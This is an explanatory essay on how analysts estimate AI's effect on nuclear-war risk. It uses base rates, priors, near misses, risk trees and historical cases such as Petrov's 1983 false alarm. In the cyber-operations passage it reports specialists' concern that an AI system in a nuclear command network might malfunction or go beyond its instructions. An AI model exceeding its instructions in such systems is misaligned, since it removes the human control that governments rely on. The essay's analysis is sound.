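# Estimating AI's effect on nuclear risk with expert judgement, scenarios and wargames

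## What is being estimated, and how AI could change it

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Only the United States has used them in war, against Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Each state has a system of nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures it uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. Computers have been part of these systems for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) based on machine learning is newer, and it learns patterns from data, whereas older programs followed rules written by people. Its best-known products, large language models, can draft plans and give advice in ordinary prose.

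There is almost no historical data for estimating whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. Analysts instead estimate the probability of each of the possible steps leading to war, survey experts and skilled forecasters, write scenarios, run wargames, and appoint red teams to look for flaws in the results. To produce a usable number, they first have to define the event, the period, and the baseline for comparison.

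### The outcomes

The broadest outcome that people forecast is any nuclear use, which means at least one nuclear explosion, whatever the death toll. Nuclear catastrophe is an event in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people, the threshold in the largest survey of experts on the subject. All-out nuclear war means that the warring states fire most of the nuclear weapons they can deliver. Every catastrophe is also a nuclear use, so a forecaster who gives catastrophe a higher probability than nuclear use has made a mistake. AI may affect these outcomes differently. For example, software that helped two governments stop after the first explosion would lower the probability of catastrophe without changing the probability of any nuclear use.

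The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A risk of 1 percent a year comes to about 18 percent over twenty years, so an estimate of "1 percent" is ambiguous unless it states the period.

Nuclear weapons could be used in several ways, and AI affects each differently. Deliberate use is a launch based on accurate information, as in the US bombing of Hiroshima. Inadvertent use is a launch in the mistaken belief of being under attack. This has never happened, but *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, in The New Republic, recounts that observers during the Cold War once mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet nuclear attack. Accidental use is a detonation without direction from leaders. This has never happened either, but in 2007 a US Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing that the warheads were live.

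### AI's effect as a comparison

"AI's effect on nuclear risk" only means something as a comparison between two worlds. Let $P_1$ be the probability of nuclear catastrophe over the next ten years if states use AI in some stated way, and $P_0$ the probability over the same ten years if they use it in some other stated way, everything else up to today being equal. The effect can then take either of two forms:

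$$D = P_1 - P_0 \qquad\qquad RR = \frac{P_1}{P_0}$$

$D$ is the difference in risk in percentage points, and $RR$ is the relative risk, where 1 means no change. With invented figures, a rise from 2 to 3 percent gives a difference of one percentage point and a relative risk of 1.5. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 percent gives the same relative risk but a difference of only 0.1 percentage points. Two experts whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold can therefore still agree on how much AI changes it proportionally. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs to know the difference.

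AI can have large effects on nuclear risk that cancel out, leaving a relative risk of 1. Suppose 40 percent of the risk comes from inadvertent use and 60 percent from deliberate use, and AI halves the first while raising the second by a third. The relative risk is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.33, or about 1. A state that kept the helpful applications of AI and gave up the harmful ones would lower the total risk to 0.8, a 20 percent reduction.

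An estimate of $P_0$ often starts from a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in comparable past cases. Forecasters are tested on their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 percent chance will happen.

Estimates of AI's effect are most often vague about the world they compare against. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), a study of the five nuclear-weapon states with permanent seats on the UN Security Council, notes that older AI techniques are already part of their command systems, so a world without AI is no longer the status quo. An analyst could instead compare against a world where AI stays at its present level, one where it is kept out of nuclear command but spreads through the rest of the armed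 forces, or one where only one side adopts it. The estimate depends on which is chosen. For example, if the comparison world keeps AI out of nuclear command but lets navies use it to hunt submarines, submarine-hunting drones exist in both worlds and the estimate leaves out their effect.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts that AI in early warning could raise a false alarm. But in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he judges that risk to be probably modest compared with the risk of a false alarm from the semi-automated system the United States already runs. His claim depends entirely on this choice of comparison, because the same software might look reckless compared with a perfect human watch officer. Long gives no error rates for either system, so the claim rests on his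 judgement.

### Adoption as a cause and adoption as a symptom

A conditional probability is the probability of one event supposing that another has occurred. An expert could estimate the probability of catastrophe given that states adopt AI in nuclear command, and the probability given that they do not. The difference between the two does not measure AI's effect if something else drives both adoption and war. Fear of a competitor plausibly drives both. According to the P5 study, fear of falling behind a competitor may push states to install systems whose reliability nobody has verified. Fear of a competitor is also a reason why wars start.

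A made-up example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose half of possible futures are tense and half are calm. Catastrophe has a 3 percent chance in a tense future and a 1 percent chance in a calm one, and AI changes neither figure. States adopt AI in 80 percent of the tense futures and 20 percent of the calm ones. The risk is then 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1, or 2.6 percent, among futures with adoption and 1.4 percent among those without it. The ratio is nearly 1.9 even though AI has no effect on the risk, because adoption is more common in tense futures, which are more dangerous.

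Statisticians use different notation for the two ideas. $P(C \mid A)$ is the probability of catastrophe $C$ once we learn that adoption $A$ has happened, and $P(C \mid \mathrm{do}(A))$ is the probability if someone caused adoption directly, without changing its usual causes. Only the second belongs in the formulas for AI's effect.

The Soviet Union is a real example of the problem. It built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once activated and if certain conditions held, would enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership. According to Long, the Soviet state made this choice because it had no clear line of succession and little trust between civilians and the military, so it was unwilling to delegate authority to commanders or name successors as the United States did. States with the strongest motive to automate may be the ones that were already most worried about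 a surprise attack. Comparing them with states that do not automate would attribute the effects of those earlier worries to automation.

An estimate of AI's effect should hold constant any tension that existed before adoption, because it is a rival explanation, but not the tension that adoption creates, because that is part of the effect. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts arms racing first among the ways AI raises the risk, because leaders who think second place in AI means permanent defeat feel less secure as everyone spends more. A good survey question would therefore fix the state of the world up to a given date, suppose that a policy changes AI use on that date, and leave everything afterwards free to change in response.

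### Where AI enters nuclear work

Asking about "AI" in general also lumps together uses with little in common. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a roundtable on AI and nuclear weapons with more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and philanthropy. Participants sorted the possible uses into eight areas of nuclear work, and the Federation published the results in March. The right-hand column below combines their judgements with Long's.

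| Area | What AI could do | How risky |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Automate parts of weapons research, such as simulating explosions and ageing | Participants: less risky |
| Situation monitoring | Combine data from many sensors, including early warning of launches | Participants: could add to errors; Long: modest beside today's system |
| Decision-making | Support conferences among leaders and advise the president | Participants: possibly extreme |
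| Planning | Draft and check war plans and target lists | Long: towards the low end |
| Communications | Route messages and rebuild broken links | Long: low |
| Diagnostics and maintenance | Monitor equipment and predict failures | Long: low |
| Force management | Help with training, logistics and deployments | Long: modest or negligible |
| Force direction | Anything from sturdier links for passing orders to fully automatic launch | Long: low for links, high for AI that redesigns an attack |

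These are opinions from one day's discussion and one essay, and nobody attached a probability to any of them, but they show why a single figure for "AI in nuclear command" would be hard to interpret. Force direction alone includes both a radio network that repairs itself and a machine that can start a war. Long also describes software that would reassign missiles during an attack when one fails at launch. This might let a state manage with fewer weapons, but he still places it at the dangerous end of the range if it acts on its own.

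The roundtable did not agree on whether AI will make the nuclear world safer. One reason to expect such disagreement is that the risks and benefits often come from the same technical properties, according to the European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025). So each of the main pathways from AI to nuclear risk has a harmful and a protective version.

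### The main pathways

**Early warning.** American early warning relies on infrared and radar data. AI could compare a suspicious signal with records of earlier missile launches and with intelligence on the readiness of the other side's forces, and so filter out false alarms that could lead to inadvertent nuclear use. NTI, a think tank on nuclear security, also lists better early warning and more reliable communication among the possible benefits. But AI could also make early warning less reliable, because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a system on and an opponent may feed it deceptive inputs. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, counts such built-in vulnerabilities among the main nuclear risks of military AI.

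**Advice to leaders.** A US president facing a nuclear decision has a binder of reference material, the "Black Book". Long imagines replacing it in stages, first putting the same pages on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then software that guesses what the president is looking for, and finally software that recommends a course of action with its pros and cons. No single step looks outrageous, but each probably adds risk. Faster access to facts could correct a leader's mistake, but the software could also overwhelm the leader with options that it had ranked and that no adviser had time to question.

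AI Frontiers rejects much of this worry. It argues that politicians do not hand over the gravest decision of their lives, and that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power with a machine. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that the United States or China would automate launch. It is less persuasive about AI's influence on the decision, since a president who would never obey a computer may still choose from a list of options it produced. With Perimetr, at least one government also came close to automating launch when it feared that its leaders would be dead.

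**Tracking submarines and mobile missiles.** A state's second-strike force consists of the nuclear forces, such as missile submarines, that it expects to survive an attack and retaliate. A surprise attack is pointless if this force survives. Tamburrini describes proposals for uncrewed vessels that would trail missile submarines, and in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* two former US arms-control officials discuss future AI that could make the oceans transparent. On land, The New Republic reports a growing role for AI in "left of launch" operations, which aim to find and disable missiles before they fly. A state that expects to lose its hidden weapons has a reason to fire them early, and because its fear may be accurate, this would count as deliberate use. Similar capabilities could also reduce nuclear risk. Where rivals have agreed to limits, software that sorts satellite images could help check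 that each side is keeping to them.

**Cyber operations.** AI can help an attacker break into a command network, or help the network's owner find the vulnerabilities first. The particular danger of an attack is that its intent is hard to read. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reports on proposals from a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese specialists. The specialists warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, or whether the system had malfunctioned, gone beyond its instructions or come under someone else's control. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command.

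**Decision time.** A leader's time to think is the warning time minus the time staff need to assess the signal and send orders. AI lengthens it by speeding up assessment and shortens it by improving the attacking weapon. According to AI Frontiers, the traditional window was 15 to 30 minutes, and manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut it to under 10, when leaders tend to seize on the first idea suggested. How much of that loss is due to AI is debatable, because states were testing hypersonic gliding weapons before today's machine learning existed, and a fair comparison world without it would include some of them too.

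Speed can be dangerous even before any missile is launched. A panellist at the February roundtable said that slowness helps to calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels restrains everyone. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a similar fear among speakers at the 2026 Nuclear Ban Forum, that AI in defence systems may leave leaders less time to defuse a confrontation. If AI shortens assessment, the procedures around the software determine whether leaders use the saved minutes to deliberate or simply decide sooner, so an estimate has to state those procedures.

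### What states have adopted and promised

Public evidence of AI in nuclear command is limited and suggests slow adoption. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear operations are a lower priority for AI at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though there is some use of AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by China's People's Liberation Army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is only mildly reassuring, because states keep their most sensitive nuclear projects out of published tenders. By contrast, The Straits Times quotes a February 2026 finding by Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that both countries appear to be integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

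Government promises about human control are easier to document. On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have a stated policy of human control over all actions critical to such decisions, and a US defence law for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further in a non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out machines that start a nuclear decision on their own. The Assembly's voting record shows 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining.

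India told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). At a meeting in early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

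A pledge about the launch decision covers only a small part of the table above. A government can keep it while using AI to supply early-warning information, trail the other side's submarines and probe its networks. Long considers agreements on human control the easiest step to take. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, Sisson's counterpart in the US-Chinese dialogue, wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since two governments could otherwise use the same phrase for very different degrees of automation.

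Meanwhile, older nuclear agreements have been weakening or expiring. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. Daily Sabah, in *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, puts the US and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each and China's at more than 600. A conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press reports in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

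On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, found no time frame for the dialogue and no arms-control commitments. Xinhua published the full text as the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and none of its four points mentions AI.

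## What eighty years without nuclear war can and cannot show

No nuclear weapons were used in war in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026, and analysts have no firmer data than this for estimating the risk. Ordinary risks are far easier to measure. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) give the example of road traffic, which kills 1.25 million of the world's 7.6 billion people a year, so the average person's yearly risk is about one in 6,000. By comparison, there has been one nuclear war or none, depending on whether the count includes 1945.

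### What zero in 81 years implies

Dividing zero uses by 81 years gives a risk of zero, which hardly anyone believes. Statisticians avoid this answer by starting from a prior, meaning a statement of how plausible each possible yearly risk was before any data came in. Laplace's rule starts with every value from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible. If $s$ of the past $n$ years contained a nuclear use, the probability for next year is

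$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{0+1}{81+2} = \frac{1}{83} \approx 1.2\%$$

The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values close to 0 and close to 100 percent. It leads to a lower figure:

$$\frac{s+0.5}{n+1} = \frac{0.5}{82} \approx 0.6\%$$

A different method, which needs no prior, finds the highest yearly risk that is still plausible given the record. If the yearly risk is $p$, the chance of 81 years in a row without nuclear war is $(1-p)^{81}$. That chance drops to 5 percent when $p$ is about 3.6 percent, so 3.6 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly risk.

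| Method | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years, if the yearly risk stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 6% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 11% |
| 95% upper bound | 3.6% | 31% |

The last column uses the formula $1-(1-p)^{10}$. Baum and colleagues use a similar one, $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the average number of events per year and $t$ is the number of years. The two formulas give almost the same answer when the risk is low.

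The choice between the Laplace and Jeffreys priors alone changes the estimate by a factor of two. Neither prior is very believable here. Before any data, both put the chance of nuclear use in the first year at 50 percent. Each also gives the same estimate for nuclear catastrophe as for any nuclear use, because neither event has happened since 1945, although catastrophe should be rarer.

The estimate also depends on whether the analyst counts 1945. Baum and colleagues give good reasons for treating the Second World War as a special case, namely that the United States invented the weapon during the war and had no nuclear retaliation to fear. But an analyst who counts 1945 has one event in 82 years, and Laplace's rule then gives 2/84, or 2.4 percent, twice the earlier figure.

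The record also does little to rule out very low risks. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that deterrence keeps the probability of nuclear war near zero, and his colleague Scott Sagan replied that accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation could still cause a war. If an annual risk of 0.01 percent stands in for Waltz's view and 1 percent for Sagan's, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 99 percent at the lower risk and 44 percent at the higher. The record therefore favours Waltz's view by a factor of only about 2.2, though the two risks differ by a factor of 100.

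### Why the years are not alike

All these formulas treat the years as independent and identical, like 81 tosses of the same weighted coin. Baum and colleagues reject this assumption because the risk in a given year depends on that year's politics. They note that some experts thought the chance of war between NATO and Russia rose during the Ukraine crisis of 2013 to 2015. In their baseball analogy, the Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice in 114 years, which suggests an average chance of 1.8 percent a year, but bookmakers gave the strong 2018 team about one chance in six.

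Suppose that 8 of the 81 years carried a 5 percent risk and the other 73 a 0.1 percent risk. The average is 0.58 percent, close to the Jeffreys figure, and the chance of getting through all 81 years is about 62 percent, the same as if every year had carried the average risk. The record therefore cannot show whether the risk was uneven or constant, but the two lead to very different forecasts. If the risk is uneven, next year's is 5 percent with a crisis and 0.1 percent without one, so a forecaster has to know whether a crisis is coming.

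The years are not independent either. A crisis can run from December into January, and governments change their behaviour after a scare, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up their hotline in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Such learning lowers the risk, so an average over the whole period would overstate today's risk. But a long peace can also make people overconfident. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, a review of scholarship on nuclear crises, argues that overconfidence in the ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and that the death of the last senior witness of the Cuban crisis makes the problem worse.

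### Why waiting will not reveal AI's effect

One might hope that time will settle the question. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.5 percent without AI and 1 percent with it, a relative risk of 2 that would alarm any government. After twenty peaceful years with AI in use, an analyst could compare how well the two figures predicted the peace:

$$\left(\frac{0.995}{0.99}\right)^{20} \approx 1.1$$

Twenty years without nuclear war favour the hypothesis that AI didn't change the risk over the hypothesis that AI doubled it by a factor of about 1.1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would end up about 52.5 percent confident that AI didn't change the risk. It would take about 457 years without nuclear war to favour that hypothesis by a factor of ten.

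Even a nuclear war would be only weak evidence that AI had doubled the risk. War in a given year is twice as probable under the higher figure, so the same analyst would move only from 50 to 67 percent in favour of that view. Years without nuclear war are more informative about very large effects. About 50 such years would cut the odds that AI had raised the yearly risk tenfold, from 0.5 to 5 percent, by a factor of ten, but that is still far too long to wait when deciding which systems to install.

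The calculation also understates how hard it is to measure AI's effect, because it assumes that only AI changes. But states adopt AI piece by piece while alliances and arsenals also change, and there is no similar world without AI for comparison.

### Near misses as extra evidence

Nuclear wars are too rare to count, so many analysts count the times one nearly happened. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute report, compares six lists of nuclear close calls. The longest, the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear close calls* (2016), has 24 cases between 1956 and 2016, or one every two and a half years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* has 13, all American or Russian. Chatham House, a London think tank, has 12. The shortest, in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (Tertrais, 2017),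 has three cases in which leaders very seriously considered using nuclear weapons, or one every 24 years.

As Williams and colleagues note, none of these lists rigorously defines a close call, which partly explains why their counts vary. Using a looser criterion, Baum and colleagues compiled a longer list of 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. Some lists also mix different dangers. Between the 1950s and the 2000s there were at least 32 "Broken Arrows", the US military's term for the accidental launch, firing, detonation, theft or loss of a nuclear weapon. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, separates accidents that could have set off a warhead from early-warning alarms, because in most cases even a detonation would probably not have led to nuclear escalation.

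The estimated risk of nuclear war depends only weakly on how many close calls a list includes. None of the Future of Life Institute's 24 cases ended in nuclear war, so Laplace's rule, applied to close calls instead of years, gives each a 1 in 26 chance of doing so. At one close call every two and a half years, the risk is about 1.5 percent a year. Tertrais's three cases give a 1 in 5 chance each, and at one every 24 years the risk is about 0.8 percent a year. The longer list has eight times as many cases but yields less than twice the risk. Both results are close to the 1.2 percent from counting years, because all three calculations rest on the fact that no nuclear war has happened.

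Near misses add information only if someone can judge how near they were. If historians established that one incident since 1945 had an even chance of ending in nuclear war, that incident alone would imply an average risk of about 0.6 percent a year. Baum and colleagues decline to rate how close their 60 incidents came to nuclear war because experts disagree. Models that multiply the rate of false alarms by the chance of each later step toward war need such ratings.

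The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to rate how close an incident came to nuclear use. According to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), the Soviet Union had sent four submarines to the Atlantic with authority to launch a nuclear attack without approval from central command. US forces dropped depth charges to force one of them to the surface. In some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov only helped to calm Savitsky down, and the submarine never came close to firing. An analyst might give the incident a 50 percent chance of nuclear use based on the first version and well under 1 percent based on the second.

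The submarine incident also stayed secret for decades, so more recent cases may still be hidden. The political scientist Andrew Bennett warns that secrecy will keep the known cases biased and incomplete, but argues that a better list could help establish a lower bound on nuclear risk. A lower bound makes sense for the number of close calls, since the true number is presumably higher than the published one, but less so for the probability of war, because some of the published cases may never have been close.

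### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was in charge at Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Alarms indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile and then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

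Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) describes the alarm as nearly leading to nuclear war and credits Petrov's judgement with preventing it. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House study, extends this fragility reading to other incidents. It argues that the world has been lucky and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. The timing of Petrov's alarm supports this view, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and relations with Washington were very tense. A more obedient officer might have reported the alarm as genuine to leaders who already feared an attack.

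On the opposite reading, the safeguards worked. The Soviet military had put an officer in the bunker to check the satellites, and he did. Ground radar provided a second source of evidence, which sunlight on clouds could not affect. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so war would have required further mistakes by people above him. This is why Podvig argues that such incidents can be understood only in the context of Soviet nuclear doctrine, operations and command.

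Tertrais extends this reading to the whole period since Nagasaki. He reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been prudent and careful. He rates the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The historian Francis Gavin (2020) is similarly sceptical, writing in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

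How close the alarm came to causing a war depends on what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. It came very close if they would have launched on his word, but was never close if they would have waited for radar or the first explosions. No experiment can settle this now, though the radar check and Petrov's lack of launch authority make "one decision away from nuclear war" look too strong. The case gives less support to general confidence in the safeguards. Petrov's best argument was that five missiles were too few for a real attack, and he could not have made it if the same fault had shown five hundred. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) warns that people in a crisis use mental shortcuts and often decide on gut feeling. Petrov's gut feeling was right, but an officer who felt that the attack was real would also have been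 trusting his gut.

Whether AI would have helped depends on which part of the system it replaced. A detector that recognised reflected sunlight would have prevented the alarm. Software replacing Petrov would have needed his knowledge of how a war was likely to begin, which was not in the satellite data. Software that merged satellite and radar readings into a single score might have helped, but it could also have turned two independent checks into one, so that a single error defeated both.

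### Survivorship bias

Anyone looking back on the past eighty years will see a record without human extinction, however dangerous those years were, because a nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to look back. Baum and colleagues draw on work by Milan Ćirković and others to argue that the true risk is therefore higher than the historical frequency suggests.

How much higher depends on how many people the war would have killed. One way to see this is to weight each possible history by the share of humanity left to look back on it. Let $q$ be the chance that a war happened at some point in the period, and $f$ the fraction of people it would have killed. The probability that a randomly chosen survivor looks back on peace is

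$$\frac{1-q}{1-qf}$$

Suppose $q$ is 50 percent. If the war would have killed everyone, $f$ is 1 and every survivor sees peace, so they can learn nothing about $q$ from it. If it would have killed half of humanity, 67 percent of survivors see peace. If it would have killed 10 million people out of 8 billion, the threshold for nuclear catastrophe, the figure is 50.03 percent, almost exactly the true chance of peace. For a single bomb on a military base, the difference is even smaller. Survivorship bias is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the record on limited nuclear use, but it is a serious problem when estimating the risk of extinction.

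Philosophers disagree about what survival shows even in the extreme case, where a nuclear war would have left no one alive to observe it. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, yet he can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival would be some evidence that the danger was low.

Baum and colleagues describe a milder bias that also applies to smaller nuclear wars. If a second nuclear war had happened and most people had survived, today's theories of international relations would be different, and so would expectations about the next nuclear war. The experts who now judge the risk trained in a world where deterrence held.

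### Borrowing from aviation and air defence

When an event is too rare to have a measurable frequency, forecasters often use the base rate of a reference class, a set of similar past cases. For AI in nuclear command, the obvious candidates are other fields where people have automated fast, dangerous decisions. An analyst could compare accident rates before and after automation, calculate the relative risk, and apply it to nuclear war.

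The answer depends on the reference class. Commercial flying became far safer over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits, which suggests a relative risk below 1, although better engines, radar and training also helped. Air defence is less encouraging, because highly automated US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 by mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. A relative risk estimated from either class would not apply to nuclear command, for several reasons.

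Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so engineers can measure small changes in the accident rate and fix the causes. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after software in each plane acted on a single faulty sensor and pushed the nose down. Investigators published the causes, and regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed it. Nuclear forces have few serious alarms to learn from and keep many of them secret. They also face opponents who may try to deceive their sensors, a threat airliners rarely face.

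Air defence does involve opponents, but its crews have reason to expect real attacks. Suppose a warning is 1,000 times as likely to appear when an attack is real as when it is not. In a war where one contact in ten is hostile, the warning makes an attack about 99 percent probable. In a calm year, the chance that a nuclear attack is under way at a given moment might be one in a million, and the same warning would raise it to only about 0.1 percent. An air-defence officer who fires and an early-warning officer who waits may therefore both be reasoning correctly, even if their equipment is equally good. A severe nuclear crisis would narrow the difference in how likely an attack was before the warning, making air defence a better guide to nuclear early warning.

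Another difference is that a Patriot crew could fire by itself, whereas several more people normally have to believe a false alarm in a nuclear early-warning centre before anyone launches. However, a crew that shoots down the wrong aircraft can stop and investigate, while a government cannot recall nuclear missiles once it has launched them.

Two events in September 1983 provide a small test of the method. On 1 September, the Soviet service that employed Petrov shot down the South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September, the same service held back when its satellites reported an attack. A forecaster who used the first event as the reference class for the second would have predicted the wrong response. A list of ways to fail transfers better from these fields. An analyst can check a particular nuclear system for failures such as reliance on a single sensor or a crew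 that trusts the display too much.

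## Breaking the risk into steps

Engineers who assess a new nuclear reactor, like analysts of nuclear war, have almost no past disasters to count. The engineers use probabilistic risk analysis, in which they divide a possible meltdown into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer, notes that this method has made reactors, space systems and the disposal of chemical weapons safer, partly by exposing failures nobody had foreseen. An analyst who applies it to nuclear war can use data for the steps that have happened and needs judgement only for the rest.

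### Trees and ladders

An event tree starts from an event, such as a crisis, and branches forward through what could happen next. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through its causes, joining them with AND where the disaster needs all of them and with OR where any one is enough. An escalation ladder is an ordered list of thresholds that a conflict may cross on the way to all-out nuclear war. Adding a probability to each move between thresholds turns the ladder into an event tree.

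The arithmetic is the same for all of them. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and then adds up the paths:

$$P(\text{path}) = P(S_1)\times P(S_2\mid S_1)\times P(S_3\mid S_1,S_2)\times\cdots \qquad P(\text{war}) = \sum_k P(\text{path}_k)$$

Here $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the steps, and each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crisis has a 4 percent chance of starting this year. A crisis has a 5 percent chance of producing a convincing false alarm, and leaders who receive such an alarm have a 10 percent chance of launching. That path has a probability of 0.02 percent. If a crisis also has a 1 percent chance of ending in a deliberate strike, that path adds 0.04 percent, and the total is 0.06 percent. The probabilities can be added only if the paths cannot both happen, so the analyst counts each war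 under whichever path led to the first launch.

Even a tree with a single fork can be informative. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports expert forecasts of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030. The forecasters put the chance at 1.3 percent overall, 3.4 percent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1 percent if it does not. If the three figures are consistent, they imply about a 9 percent chance of deployment. Hu, Kamel and Story call deployment the most consequential amplifier of the risk, but the forecasts alone cannot establish that, because deployment, like the adoption of AI, is more likely in a world that is already dangerous. This may explain part of the threefold difference.

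### Hellman's estimate from Cuban crises

Hellman applied the method to nuclear war in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) and concluded that the level of risk at the time was unacceptable. Working alone, he considered only one trigger, a crisis over Cuba, and divided the route to full-scale war into four steps. He later explained his figures in a Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

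In 50 years of nuclear deterrence he found three events that could have started a Cuban crisis: the placing of US missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the US plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6 percent a year. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a crisis, so he gave the second step a probability of one in three. Multiplying the rate by this probability gives a 2 percent chance of a Cuban crisis each year.

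Hellman had no data for the step from crisis to nuclear use, so he relied on what participants in the 1962 crisis had said about the risk. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1 percent, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman chose a range of 10 to 50 percent. He discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because they had not known about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines and had given too little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion.

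The result is a 0.2 to 1 percent chance of nuclear use each year, the same range that *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) attributes to Hellman. He compared the danger of full-scale war to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a yearly chance of catastrophic failure below 0.0001 percent. Their combined risk is roughly 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, which is consistent with a 10 to 50 percent chance that nuclear use would escalate to full-scale war.

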